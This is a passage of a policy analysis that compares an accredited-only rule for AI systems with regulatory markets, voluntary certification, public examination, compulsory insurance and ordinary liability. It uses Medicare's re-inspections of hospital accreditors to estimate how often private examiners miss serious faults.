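The argument holds only if accreditors can recruit people skilled enough to find faults and the government lets them change their tests. Medicare would not meet the second condition, because its accreditors need CMS's approval to change their standards. A legislature that copied deemed status closely would lose much of the speed that private examiners are supposed to bring.

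Someone must also pay to develop the tests before there are customers for them. The Certification Working Group warned that "none of this investment happens without a reasonable market signal", and thought it would help even if a large agency only gave informal notice that a requirement was a year or two away. Galdon Clavell and Magaard likewise write that "capacity follows funded demand". They found fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems published over a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. An article in Fortune (2026) makes the same case for the FRONTIER Act, predicting that it will attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers to verification.

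The British market suggests that demand for AI assurance can grow without a mandate. A government study cited by Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted 524 firms selling AI assurance there in 2024, including 84 specialists, although Britain had no general rule requiring accredited AI. A mandate would make demand more certain, but that certainty would also reduce the pressure on accreditors to do good work. The investment argument succeeds only if accreditors spend the income on better tests, and they have little reason to do so unless they can lose their recognition for poor results.

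### Regulatory markets step by step

Hadfield and Clark's proposal is the most developed version of compulsory private oversight. Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) already described it almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. Applied to banks that use AI, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. These can be numerical, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or general, such as public confidence in the financial system.
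2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Every bank must hire one of them, but can switch to another.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements and checks compliance, for instance by automatically sampling the bank's transactions and testing its AI systems. The government can authorise it to collect fines.
5. The government audits random transactions from each regulator's clients, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose results are poor.

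Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but Hadfield and Clark do not want them to compete on how well they protect the public, because the licence is supposed to ensure that protection. This works only where the government can measure the outcome, as it can with car accidents and fraudulent payments. It cannot count attacks with AI-designed biological weapons and adjust licences accordingly.

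In Hadfield and Clark's example for that risk, developers of the most advanced models would have to hire a licensed company for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harm. An expert group would license companies whose testing "warrants high confidence" that non-state attackers could not use a model to help them make toxins. The licence would depend on expert judgement about methods rather than on measured results, much as Medicare's recognition of accreditors does.

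Competition among regulators also requires enough customers. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, Hadfield and Clark expect it will be hard to sustain several regulators. Making deployers the customers would help, since there are thousands of banks and hospitals, but an accredited-only rule would not help if developers pay for approval.

Hadfield and Clark also warn about weak public oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had no formal government supervision and were shielded from liability for their errors. The American aviation regulator underfunded its oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Supervising five or ten private regulators should be easier than supervising 1,000 companies, but the government would still need money, technical staff and the will to revoke a licence.

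### Private governance and Fathom's model

Ball's proposal, which he calls private governance, rewards certification instead of requiring it. A government commission licenses private bodies, and a developer can choose to have one certify it and audit it every year. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's models cannot sue the developer in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly or deceitfully, or if the private body withdraws its certification.

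Ball relies on a collective penalty to keep developers from choosing the most lenient examiner. If the commission revokes a private examiner's licence for negligence, all of that examiner's clients lose their protection at once. But this might make the commission reluctant to act against an examiner that certifies most of the industry.

Two features of Ball's plan fit badly with an accredited-only rule. He would examine whole companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly. A hospital therefore could not look up whether a particular model had passed. He also wants developers to be free to stay outside the system, so that their choices show whether it is better than ordinary liability, and a mandate would remove that test.

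Fathom's IVO model is also voluntary. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* gives four reasons for it:

- Technical experts, not legislators, would write the criteria.
- They could keep revising them as the technology changed.
- Customers would reward safer companies.
- States could recognise one another's decisions, as they do with driving licences.

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813 and reports that Governor Newsom signed an order on 18 September to speed up its implementation (Fathom, 2026). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that a bipartisan draft federal AI law released in June 2026 also names independent verification organizations (IVOs).

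The third reason depends on customers caring enough about verification to pay for it. Hadfield and Freedman therefore look to lawsuits, insurers and purchasing rules to create demand. They also suggest that governments could make market access conditional on verification by an IVO licensed anywhere in a trusted network. This would help countries that lack the capacity to examine AI themselves. Verification would then be voluntary only for developers that did not want to sell in a country with this requirement.

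### Certificates for deployed systems

Papakonstantinou and colleagues expect procurement to have the effect of a mandate. Their precedent is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customer data. No law required it, but large buyers began to demand it from their suppliers, and it became compulsory in practice. This is good evidence that buyers can create something close to a mandate, but it doesn't show whether suppliers with a SOC 2 report are more secure.

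They want certifiers to be independent, to produce results that buyers can compare, and to examine the deployed system and its users, not just the model. Certifiers would measure benefits as well as harms. None of the ten standards, laws and tools they reviewed requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Certificates would come in tiers, with the lowest based on evidence that many developers already collect. Those developers could get certified at little cost, but a law that accepted the lowest tier might add little to what developers do now.

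Saparning addresses the narrower question of whether an AI may operate in a particular place, for a particular purpose and under particular conditions. An examiner would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and professional rules, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. The system would pass only if every score reached the threshold for that use and jurisdiction, so high accuracy could not make up for poor human control. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to reach the threshold.

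A deployment that passed would receive a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date. A hospital's purchasing software or an insurer could check the certificate automatically, and the issuer could revoke it after an accident or a major change. This would make an accredited-only rule easier to follow, because deployers would know at once when an approval had lapsed.

The scoring needs more work. Saparning defines risk as the expected likelihood and severity of harm but requires a high score to pass, so a higher score would have to mean lower risk. Digital signatures prove that nobody has altered the evidence, but not that the accreditor ran the right tests.

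### A city buys a benefits-screening system

Suppose a city agency wants software that reads applications for housing benefit and flags apparently ineligible ones for a caseworker to review. Without an accredited-only rule, the agency can buy any lawful product. It receives the developer's accuracy figures and must check them itself, hire someone to check them, or trust them. A small agency may well do no testing.

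With the rule, the agency chooses from a list. The accreditor takes over the checks that are the same for every city, but others depend on local rules, applicants and staff:

| Matter | Accreditor checks | Agency still checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the system flags eligible and ineligible test cases | How many flags are right among the city's own applicants |
| Fairness | Error rates for different groups in the test data | Error rates for local groups that the test data lacks |
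| Purpose | Whether the system does what the developer claims | Whether that matches the city's eligibility rules |
| Security | How the developer stores and protects data | Who in the agency has access |
| Human review | Whether staff can see reasons and override a flag | Whether caseworkers do override wrong flags, and whether applicants can appeal |
| Updates | Whether the developer reports changes | Whether the agency is running the approved version |

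Suppose the accreditor finds that the system correctly flags 95% of ineligible applications and wrongly flags 5% of eligible ones. If half of the test applications were ineligible, 95% of the system's flags in testing were right. But if only 200 of the city's 10,000 applicants (2%) are ineligible, the system flags 190 of them, along with 490 of the 9,800 who are eligible. Only 28% of its flags are then right, even though the accreditor made no mistake.

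Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that performance claims have collapsed in this way in systems they evaluated. They also describe a national child-welfare model in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children. It was meant to predict risk to children but mostly detected poverty. An accreditor could find that fault by asking what the predictions measured. An accreditor that checked only whether they matched past records could miss it and approve the system for every city.

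The rule would help this agency only if the certificate stated which version the accreditor tested, on what kinds of applicants and for what purpose. The accreditor should report both error rates so that the agency can do the calculation above with its own numbers. The agency would also need to keep testing locally after buying from the list. A small agency that would otherwise test nothing has the most to gain. A large agency with its own analysts gains less and may lose access to an unlisted product that suits its applicants better.

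## The case for voluntary certification, public examiners or insurance

Part of the burden of an accredited-only rule falls on deployers that have to give up a better unlisted product, and critics think there are cheaper or more reliable ways to prevent harm. Some would keep private certifiers but let buyers choose uncertified products. A second group would replace the accreditor with a public agency, a third would replace it with an insurer, and a fourth wants no approval step.

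### Voluntary certification with a legal benefit

Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can choose to have its system certified, which helps its defence if someone later sues. Buyers can still choose any product, and the government does not have to decide in advance which systems need approval. Fathom's Andrew Freedman told MeriTalk that an "entirely optional certification" would count towards showing that a developer had met the standard of care.

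How much the certificate helps depends on its legal form. Suppose a certified system injures someone, who then sues for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care:

- With an affirmative defence, the developer wins by proving that the system was certified, even if the victim proves carelessness.
- With a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took care until the victim produces evidence that it did not.
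- If the certificate is mere evidence, the jury hears about it and gives it whatever weight seems right.

California's SB 813 would at first have made certification an affirmative defence, but the bill ended up treating it only as evidence. The March 2025 version of the defence covered all claims for personal injury and property damage except those involving intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity" and noted that it would protect deployers and users as well as developers.

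The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer, and the certifier would at most lose its designation. Deployers would also have a reason not to look for dangers, since what they found might be used to show intent. An accredited-only rule would have the same defect if it excused hospitals from liability whenever they bought an accredited system.

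In response, the bill's author agreed to a rebuttable presumption of due care that protected only developers. A victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The benefit to developers was probably small, because anyone suing for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. The bill then stalled in a Senate committee on 23 May 2025, according to the legislative record on Plural. By January 2026, a Senate floor analysis listed no liability benefit in its summary of the revised bill. The enacted clause on audits as evidence came from amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

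Even that clause may add little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, had told the Senate committee that courts could already consider whether a company followed industry standards. TechNet, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, complained in January 2026 that the bill lacked "clear incentives". Developers have little reason to apply unless the legal benefit is strong, but a strong benefit takes away victims' remedies.

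In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a public agency that would certify AI systems but could not ban uncertified ones. Developers that stayed uncertified would face greater liability, because victims would have to prove negligence only if the system was certified. If a certified system caused harm and every company involved was insolvent, the victim could claim from a fund run by the agency. After each successful negligence suit over a certified design, the agency would publish a report like those that follow aviation accidents.

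Uncertified systems would remain lawful, but their developers, sellers and operators would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so a patient could collect the full damages from the hospital, which would then have to seek reimbursement from the developer.

This puts a price on choosing an uncertified product. Suppose an uncertified scan reader saves a hospital $100,000 a year but adds a 2% yearly chance of a $2 million judgment. The extra expected cost is $40,000 a year, so the hospital would still come out ahead. If the chance were 10%, the expected cost would be $200,000 and the hospital would do better to buy a certified product. A ban would prevent the hospital from using the uncertified reader in either case.

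The calculation depends on victims discovering the harm and suing. A patient with a missed tumour may well do so, but a job applicant whom software wrongly rejected may never learn why. Scherer would also presumptively exempt programs already in commercial use 12 months before the law passed. Because developers constantly update AI systems, courts would have to decide when an exempt program had become a new one.

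### Examination by a public agency

Supporters of public examination argue that private bodies lack the access, authority or independence to judge powerful companies. An article in Fortune compares AI systems with aircraft and medicines, whose makers do not have the final say on whether their products are ready.

Access is the weakest of the three grounds, because a legislature can give private examiners a right to see what they need. Illinois SB 315, which passed the legislature in 2026, gives auditors of large AI developers access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

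The argument about authority is stronger, because someone has to be able to stop a product if an examiner finds a dangerous fault in it. The same committee quotes a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a frontier model that failed safety standards, but qualified third parties would do the testing. An earlier model bill, which the blogger Zvi reviewed in *RTFB*, would have gone further and created a federal Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with emergency powers.

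The main attraction of public examiners is their independence, because a public agency doesn't compete for clients. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that private certifiers may lower their standards to win business. The first version of SB 813 also gave the state little control over these certifiers. The attorney general had to designate at least one, could not modify its plan, and would learn about its independence from its own audit of itself. Three consumer and child-advocacy groups objected to privatising regulatory authority and wanted AI regulated like other products that can do substantial harm.

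A legislature could write stricter terms, but enforcing them takes expertise. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in an essay republished by LawAI that a government able to second-guess private verifiers would need them much less. This is a good point about the skill government examiners would need, but a weaker one about how many it would need. Suppose 200 systems each need five weeks of examination. At 45 working weeks a year, examining them all would occupy about 22 examiners, while re-examining one in ten would take two or three, though they would need to be as good as the people whose work they checked.

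Public examination also has a capacity problem. Hadfield and Clark object that governments lack the technical knowledge for it, and the California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the attorney general's office was the right place for it. If a public AI examiner had a backlog like that of Medicare's state inspectors, it would also keep useful systems off the market for reasons unrelated to their safety.

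### Compulsory liability insurance

Weil would have developers of the most advanced AI buy liability insurance instead of hiring a certifier. His reason is that the insurer risks its own capital on its judgement:

1. The government sets the minimum cover that a developer must carry and checks that insurers are solvent. It does not have to judge which models are safe.
2. An insurer examines the developer, using its own specialists or an outside firm.
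3. It sets a premium and conditions, such as better security against theft of the model.
4. It keeps monitoring the developer. A new frontier training run or a public release of the model's weights triggers a fresh assessment.
5. If the AI causes harm for which the developer is liable, the insurer pays up to the policy limit.

An insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay claims, while an accreditor that makes a mistake risks only its reputation and its recognition. In Connecticut's pilot, the state may withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes harm that reveals a material deficiency in the IVO's methods, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). Insurance can also help compensate victims when a harm costs more than the developer owns.

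Weil supports this with the history of the testing laboratory UL. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy the products are usually the ones at risk. That explanation fits household goods better than workplace equipment, which employers buy and workers use.

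The main reply to the case for insurance is that insurers may be unable to judge the risk. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) base this argument on more than two decades of cyber insurance. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data. Insurers assessed clients with long questionnaires that missed technical details, and more thorough checks might have driven clients to competitors. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, which gave companies little reason to improve their security. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

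Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. There is no consensus on which safeguards work best, many incidents go unreported, and a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of clients at once. Insurers might respond by helping clients limit their liability without making anyone safer, for example by bringing in lawyers early to keep damaging information out of court.

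Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had a history of losses, and that they can set a cautious price and charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate. This is persuasive for frequent, moderate harms, where an insurer that charges too little soon finds out, but much less so for rare disasters. If an event has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores it has a 99% chance of going ten years without a claim for it. In the meantime, it can undercut more careful competitors.

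The insurer's capital also limits its incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and experts put its yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is between $1 million and $100 million a year, a range too wide to be much use in setting a premium. If the insurer has only $5 billion to lose, its own expected loss is 5% of the total expected loss, whatever the probability.

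Weil accepts that insurers will not price such extreme risks. He would make them disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, keep public oversight of catastrophic risks, and have frontier developers share the cost of a disaster caused by one of them. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest that regulators could also require catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in return for regular payments from the developer, and would lose that money if a defined disaster occurred. Trout (2024) would have the government insure developers and charge each one according to its risk, although no government could pay for an existential catastrophe either.

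Supporters of insurance disagree about where it would help most and who should provide it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sees the most potential in catastrophes that harm outsiders, and much less in small risks and product accidents, where market pressure already encourages care. Weil relies on competing insurers, whereas Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the insurance requirement through an insurer that serves only its own parent company. If Trout is right, compulsory insurance would do little about the ordinary failures of hospital and city software that an accredited-only rule is meant to prevent.

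Both proposals mainly concern developers. A version for deployers would let a hospital use any system that its insurer agreed to cover, and the insurer would need a way to examine the system. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers currently cannot see which models their clients run or whether the claimed controls exist. An accreditor could supply that information, and it would have less reason to please the developer if the insurer chose and paid it.

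### Ordinary liability without an approval gate

The last group would let deployers use any lawful system and rely on courts, disclosure and the existing rules of each sector. Its best argument is that delay causes harm that is easy to overlook. If a new scan reader would find five extra tumours a month at a hospital, a six-month wait for accreditation means that 30 patients get their diagnosis late or not at all, and nobody would hold the accreditor responsible.

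Liability also adjusts without requiring regulators to make predictions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, notes that liability rises automatically with risk and leaves the choice of precautions to AI companies, which often know best what would work. A draft federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), calls tort law better suited to AI than "static regulations or licensure".

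Some in this group oppose even special liability rules for AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that heightened penalties would deter adoption and favour well-resourced organisations over start-ups and non-profits. Accreditation fees could have a similar effect. BSA, a trade association of software companies, wanted California to establish where independent verification was needed before creating a system to govern verifiers. Its members would save money by avoiding a mandate, but the point is reasonable because examinations cost money even where they are unnecessary.

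This approach depends on the courts to protect people, and Scherer doubts that they can manage a fast-changing technology. Courts act only after someone has been hurt, and years may pass before a state's highest court settles the standard. Lawyers pick cases for the likely payment and can usually find an expert to support their side. An essay in the magazine Noema adds that AI developers are liable under general law only if they neglected well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm. A new technology has few such precautions, so a developer may have little legal reason to invent one.

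Stricter liability would address this without requiring prior approval. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm whether or not they were at fault. It exempts deployers and voids contracts that shift the developer's costs to others. But Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can hurt the people it is supposed to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth.

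Schwarcz and Wolff put more faith in compulsory reporting of risks and incidents. They think regulators would now know far more about cyberattacks if mandatory reporting had begun twenty years earlier. Reporting would help under any of these approaches, because accreditors need to know which faults to look for and insurers need data on losses. But reporting alone would not stop a hospital from using a bad system.

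### A missed tumour under each approach

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to read images from an older type of scanner, on which the developer never tested it. The hospital's radiologists notice missed tumours in the first month but keep using the software. One patient's cancer goes untreated, and she suffers losses of $2 million. A jury finds the developer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%, and state law makes each pay only its own share. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer owes $1.2 million and the hospital $800,000.

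| Approach | Who pays | Who had reason to prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited-only rule | Developer and hospital, in the shares above, unless the law adds a shield | Both of them; the accreditor too, if missing the fault could cost it recognition |
| Voluntary certification with an affirmative defence | Nobody, so the patient bears the whole loss | Mainly the certifier, to keep its designation |
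| Voluntary certification as mere evidence | Developer and hospital, unless the certificate persuades the jury that the developer was careful | Developer and hospital |
| Scherer's rule for uncertified AI | Either one can owe the full $2 million and then seek reimbursement | Everyone who built, sold or used the system, even if they were careful |
| Public examination | Developer and hospital; the agency probably pays nothing | Both of them; the agency, to avoid public blame |
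| Compulsory insurance for the developer | The developer's insurer, up to the policy limit and less any deductible; the hospital pays its own share | The insurer, the developer and the hospital |
| No approval gate | Developer and hospital, if the patient can prove carelessness | Developer and hospital |

If the developer is bankrupt, the patient would get only the hospital's $800,000 under an accredited-only rule, public examination or ordinary liability. She would still get about $2 million under compulsory insurance or Scherer's rule for uncertified systems, but Scherer's rule would make the hospital pay all of it. A legislature that adopts an accredited-only rule would therefore need to provide for compensation separately, perhaps by requiring insurance as a condition of accreditation.

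A public or private product examiner could have caught the developer's failure to test its product on older scanners, but only the hospital could have stopped its radiologists from relying on the software after the first missed tumours. Any approach that excuses deployers because they used approved software removes this check, which no examiner can replace.

### Factual disagreements

| Question | Answer that favours an accredited-only rule | Answer that favours a rival |
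|---|---|---|
| Do private examiners find serious faults? | They find most of the faults that buyers miss | They miss many, which favours public examiners or no gate |
| Do fees from developers make examiners lenient? | The threat of losing recognition keeps them strict | They compete by being lenient, which favours public examiners or insurers |
| Can a government supervise private examiners with a small expert staff? | Yes, by re-examining a sample | No, so it might as well examine the systems itself |
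| Would most developers seek certification without a mandate? | No, or only the careful ones would | Yes, for a modest legal or commercial benefit |
| Can insurers tell safe AI systems from dangerous ones? | No, they lack data and access | Yes, well enough to set premiums that reward safety |
| Do lawsuits make developers and deployers careful? | Victims often cannot detect or prove the harm | Usually, which favours no gate |
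| Does an approval stay accurate as a system changes? | Yes, if major changes trigger a new examination | It soon goes out of date, which favours insurers' monitoring or ordinary liability |
| What do delay and fees cost? | Less than the harm that examination prevents | More, because useful systems arrive late and small developers drop out |

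## Whether accreditors find serious faults

Medicare offers unusually direct evidence because a 1972 law made the government check the Joint Commission's hospital surveys and report the results to Congress every year. Between fiscal years 2007 and 2020, state inspectors re-inspected about 3,800 facilities that an accreditor had recently surveyed. In the last published results, from fiscal years 2019 and 2020, they found serious deficiencies in 149 of 458 facilities. In 133 of those 149, the accreditor had missed at least one of the serious deficiencies. The comparison is biased against accreditors, but it shows that many approved facilities had serious faults that their accreditor had not reported.

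### How state inspectors checked accreditors

CMS chose a sample of facilities each year. Within 60 days of the accreditor's survey, state inspectors carried out their own full inspection without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS staff then compared the two reports. According to GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), two experts such as nurses compared the findings on care, and two experts such as building engineers compared the findings on the building. They had no written protocol and had to judge whether each deficiency was already there when the accreditor visited. The Joint Commission could dispute their conclusions.

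In fiscal year 2019, state inspectors visited a sample of only 99 of the 3,332 hospitals with deemed status (3%) and 32 of the 2,458 hospices (1%), according to CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026).

The serious deficiencies counted here are condition-level deficiencies, which rarely lead CMS to expel a facility from Medicare. It expelled only 58 accredited facilities from January 2015 to September 2023.

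### Two ways to count missed faults

CMS reported the results as a disparity rate, the share of all re-inspected facilities where the accreditor missed a serious deficiency. In an example from the regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Survey, Certification, and Enforcement Procedures*, state inspectors visit 200 facilities and find 60 out of compliance with at least one Medicare condition. The accreditor found comparable deficiencies at only 22 of the 60.

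Disparity rate = (60 − 22) / 200 = 19%

That may sound tolerable, but the accreditor missed serious deficiencies at 38 of the 60 facilities that had them.

Miss rate = (60 − 22) / 60 = 63%

If only 30 of the 200 facilities had been out of compliance and the accreditor had caught 11 of them, the miss rate would still be 63% (19 of 30), but the disparity rate would fall to 9.5% (19 of 200). The disparity rate equals the miss rate multiplied by the share of facilities that have a serious deficiency, so it can fall when fewer facilities have one, even if the accreditor is no better at finding deficiencies.

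GAO criticised CMS for relying on the disparity rate. At the time, a rate of 20% or more triggered a review of an accreditor's recognition. GAO gave the example of an accreditor that missed all 14 deficient hospitals in a sample of 79 and still had an acceptable rate of 18%. An accreditor that never found a serious fault would avoid a review whenever fewer than a fifth of the sampled facilities had one. A CMS official told GAO that the threshold was based on what the agency thought Congress would accept rather than on empirical evidence.

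The disparity rate is still useful to buyers. It estimates how often an accredited product has a serious fault that the accreditor did not report, which a hospital choosing from a list of accredited scan readers would want to know. The miss rate is more useful to the government office that recognises accreditors, because it estimates how good an accreditor is at finding faults.

### GAO's study of 500 hospitals

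GAO analysed re-inspections, from fiscal years 2000 to 2002, of 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission. State inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 of the hospitals (31%). The Joint Commission had missed serious deficiencies in 123 of those 157 (78%). Its disparity rate, the share of all re-inspected hospitals where it missed serious deficiencies, was 25% overall and above 20% in each of the three years.

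The Joint Commission did slightly better when measured by individual deficiencies, missing 167 (69%) of the 241 that the state inspectors found. The hospitals met about 98% of the 11,000 conditions that the inspectors checked, but a single breach can be dangerous. At a Texas hospital, the Joint Commission missed failures to prepare and administer drugs lawfully and to supervise temporary and other outside nurses properly.

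The Joint Commission did worst on buildings, where it missed 87 of 107 serious deficiencies (81%). At one Alabama hospital, it overlooked exits without emergency lighting, and a fire alarm and extinguishers that nobody had inspected that year. It missed 80 of 134 deficiencies in care (60%), a category that includes nursing, infection control and pharmacy services.

### The latest results

The last full year of re-inspections was fiscal year 2019. The counts and disparity rates below come from CMS, and the miss rates are calculated from the counts.

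| Facility type | Re-inspected | Had a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed it | Disparity rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
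| All | 315 | 107 | 93 | 30% | 87% |

How home health accreditors compare with hospital accreditors depends on the measure. Their disparity rates were a fifth of those for hospital accreditors, but their miss rates were the same. The disparity rates were lower because state inspectors found far fewer serious deficiencies in home care. The main reason is that agencies that treat patients at home have no building to inspect.

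In fiscal year 2020, state inspectors made 143 visits before the pandemic stopped them in March. They found 42 facilities with serious deficiencies, and accreditors had missed 40.

CMS separates building faults from faults in care when it reports on individual hospital accreditors. It published no rates for two of the four accreditors because state inspectors had visited fewer than five of each one's hospitals in a year. The other two are the Joint Commission and DNV, a smaller competitor. The last two columns of this table give the share of re-inspected hospitals where the accreditor missed a serious fault of each kind.

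| Accreditor and fiscal year | Re-inspected | Had a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed it | Missed a care fault | Missed a building fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission, 2019 | 88 | 43 | 37 | 31% | 23% |
| Joint Commission, 2020 | 26 | 11 | 10 | 8% | 35% |
| DNV, 2019 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 43% | 29% |
| DNV, 2020 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 11% | 67% |

The Joint Commission missed serious faults in care as well as in buildings. Over the two years combined, it missed each kind in about a quarter of the re-inspected hospitals, and in some hospitals it missed both.

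The accreditors did much better on CMS's other performance measures, which covered things like sending letters on time and keeping records up to date. From 2017 to 2019 their quarterly averages on five of these measures ranged from 85% to 99%. In 2020 CMS recognised that the measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors judged compliance. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake, because late reports are much easier to count than missed faults.

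### Why accreditors miss faults

There is no sign that the Joint Commission got better at detecting serious faults after it stopped announcing its hospital surveys in advance in 2006. Advance notice lets a hospital bring in extra staff, tidy its records and repair its fire doors, and the Commission expected unannounced surveys to find more. Its miss rate was 78% in 2000–2002 and 87% in 2019–2020 (47 of 54 hospitals), a difference that could easily be chance.

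The change may also have been incomplete, since CMS found that some accreditors allowed advance notice. The 2026 rule bars accreditors from giving a facility any kind of notice and requires them to schedule surveys so that the facility cannot predict them.

Some building faults went unreported because of a Joint Commission policy. From 1995 the Commission let hospitals assess their own fire safety and write plans to correct what they found. If a hospital was keeping to a plan the Commission had approved, surveyors did not record the outstanding deficiencies.

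CMS learned more by watching accreditors work. From June 2018 to August 2019, in a pilot programme, state inspectors accompanied accreditors on 30 surveys in 17 states, including 11 of hospitals and 10 of outpatient surgery centres. CMS reported several weaknesses:

- Some surveyors kept to a strict timetable even when they had found something that needed more investigation.
- Some used yes-or-no checklists where state inspectors would have investigated in depth, and so could miss subtle problems that affected the whole facility.
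- Some may have accepted staff members' word that the facility complied, without checking documents or watching the work.
- Not all accreditors consistently inspected a facility's other sites.

CMS did not say how common each weakness was. An AI accreditor could easily have the same weaknesses. For example, it might ask whether a developer has a procedure for testing its scan reader on older scanners but not ask to see the results. Accreditors may also have a financial reason not to look closely for faults, since the facilities they survey pay them.

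### The accreditors' replies

Accreditors have objected that state inspectors apply the rules differently from one another, that facilities change between the two visits, and that the samples are small.

State inspectors probably differ in how readily they cite serious deficiencies. GAO found that inspectors in California, Illinois and Ohio cited them in more than 45% of their re-inspections, while those in Florida and New York did so in less than 10%. Louisiana's inspectors re-inspected at least 15 hospitals and cited none. If 31% of hospitals there had serious deficiencies, as in the whole sample, the chance of finding none in 15 visits would be about 0.4%. Hospitals may differ between states, but probably not enough to explain these gaps.

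State inspectors' errors raise the miss rate unfairly only when their findings are mistaken or exaggerated. If they overlook a deficient hospital, it drops out of the calculation, and the accreditor isn't blamed for missing it too. In 2019, accreditors had caught the deficiencies at 6 of the 48 hospitals that state inspectors found deficient. The accreditors' true miss rate among those hospitals could be below 50% only if state inspectors were wrong about more than 36 of them.

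Under the hospice rules in eCFR's *Consistency of survey results*, a state agency or accreditor must give CMS a corrective action plan if its disparity rate is too high.

Changes at a hospital between the two visits could make its accreditor look better or worse. The hospital may lose nurses in those 60 days, or relax once the accreditor's surveyors have gone. CMS's reviewers were supposed to discount deficiencies that had probably arisen since the accreditor's visit, but some deficiencies could not have arisen in that time. For example, a fire alarm that nobody has inspected for more than a year was already overdue or nearly overdue for inspection when the accreditor came.

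Repairs made between the two inspections are a bigger problem for the comparison. The Joint Commission complained that GAO gave it too little credit for deficiencies its surveyors found and hospitals fixed before the state arrived. Suppose 100 hospitals have a serious fault when the accreditor visits. The accreditor catches 60 of them, and 50 of those make repairs before the state inspects. State inspectors then find the 10 that haven't made repairs and the 40 that the accreditor missed. The measured miss rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, although the accreditor missed only 40% of the original 100.

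The size of this bias is hard to estimate. In 2003 the Joint Commission required improvements at 1,191 of the 1,524 hospitals it surveyed, but it gave only 13 of them conditional accreditation, a less favourable decision, and refused none. GAO noted that not all of the Commission's findings were breaches of a Medicare condition. The true miss rate is close to the published figures if most of the required improvements were minor, but it could be much lower if many concerned serious faults.

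Repairs do not distort the disparity rate in the same way, because a hospital that has fixed its fault is safer and counts as compliant. Even if accreditors find many more faults than the miss rates suggest, 42% of the hospitals re-inspected in 2019 still had a serious deficiency that their accreditor had not reported.

Whether the samples are too small depends on the claim. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with a sample. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when numbers are small.

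| Sample | Accreditor missed | Miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission hospitals, 2000–2002 | 123 of 157 | 78% | 71% to 84% |
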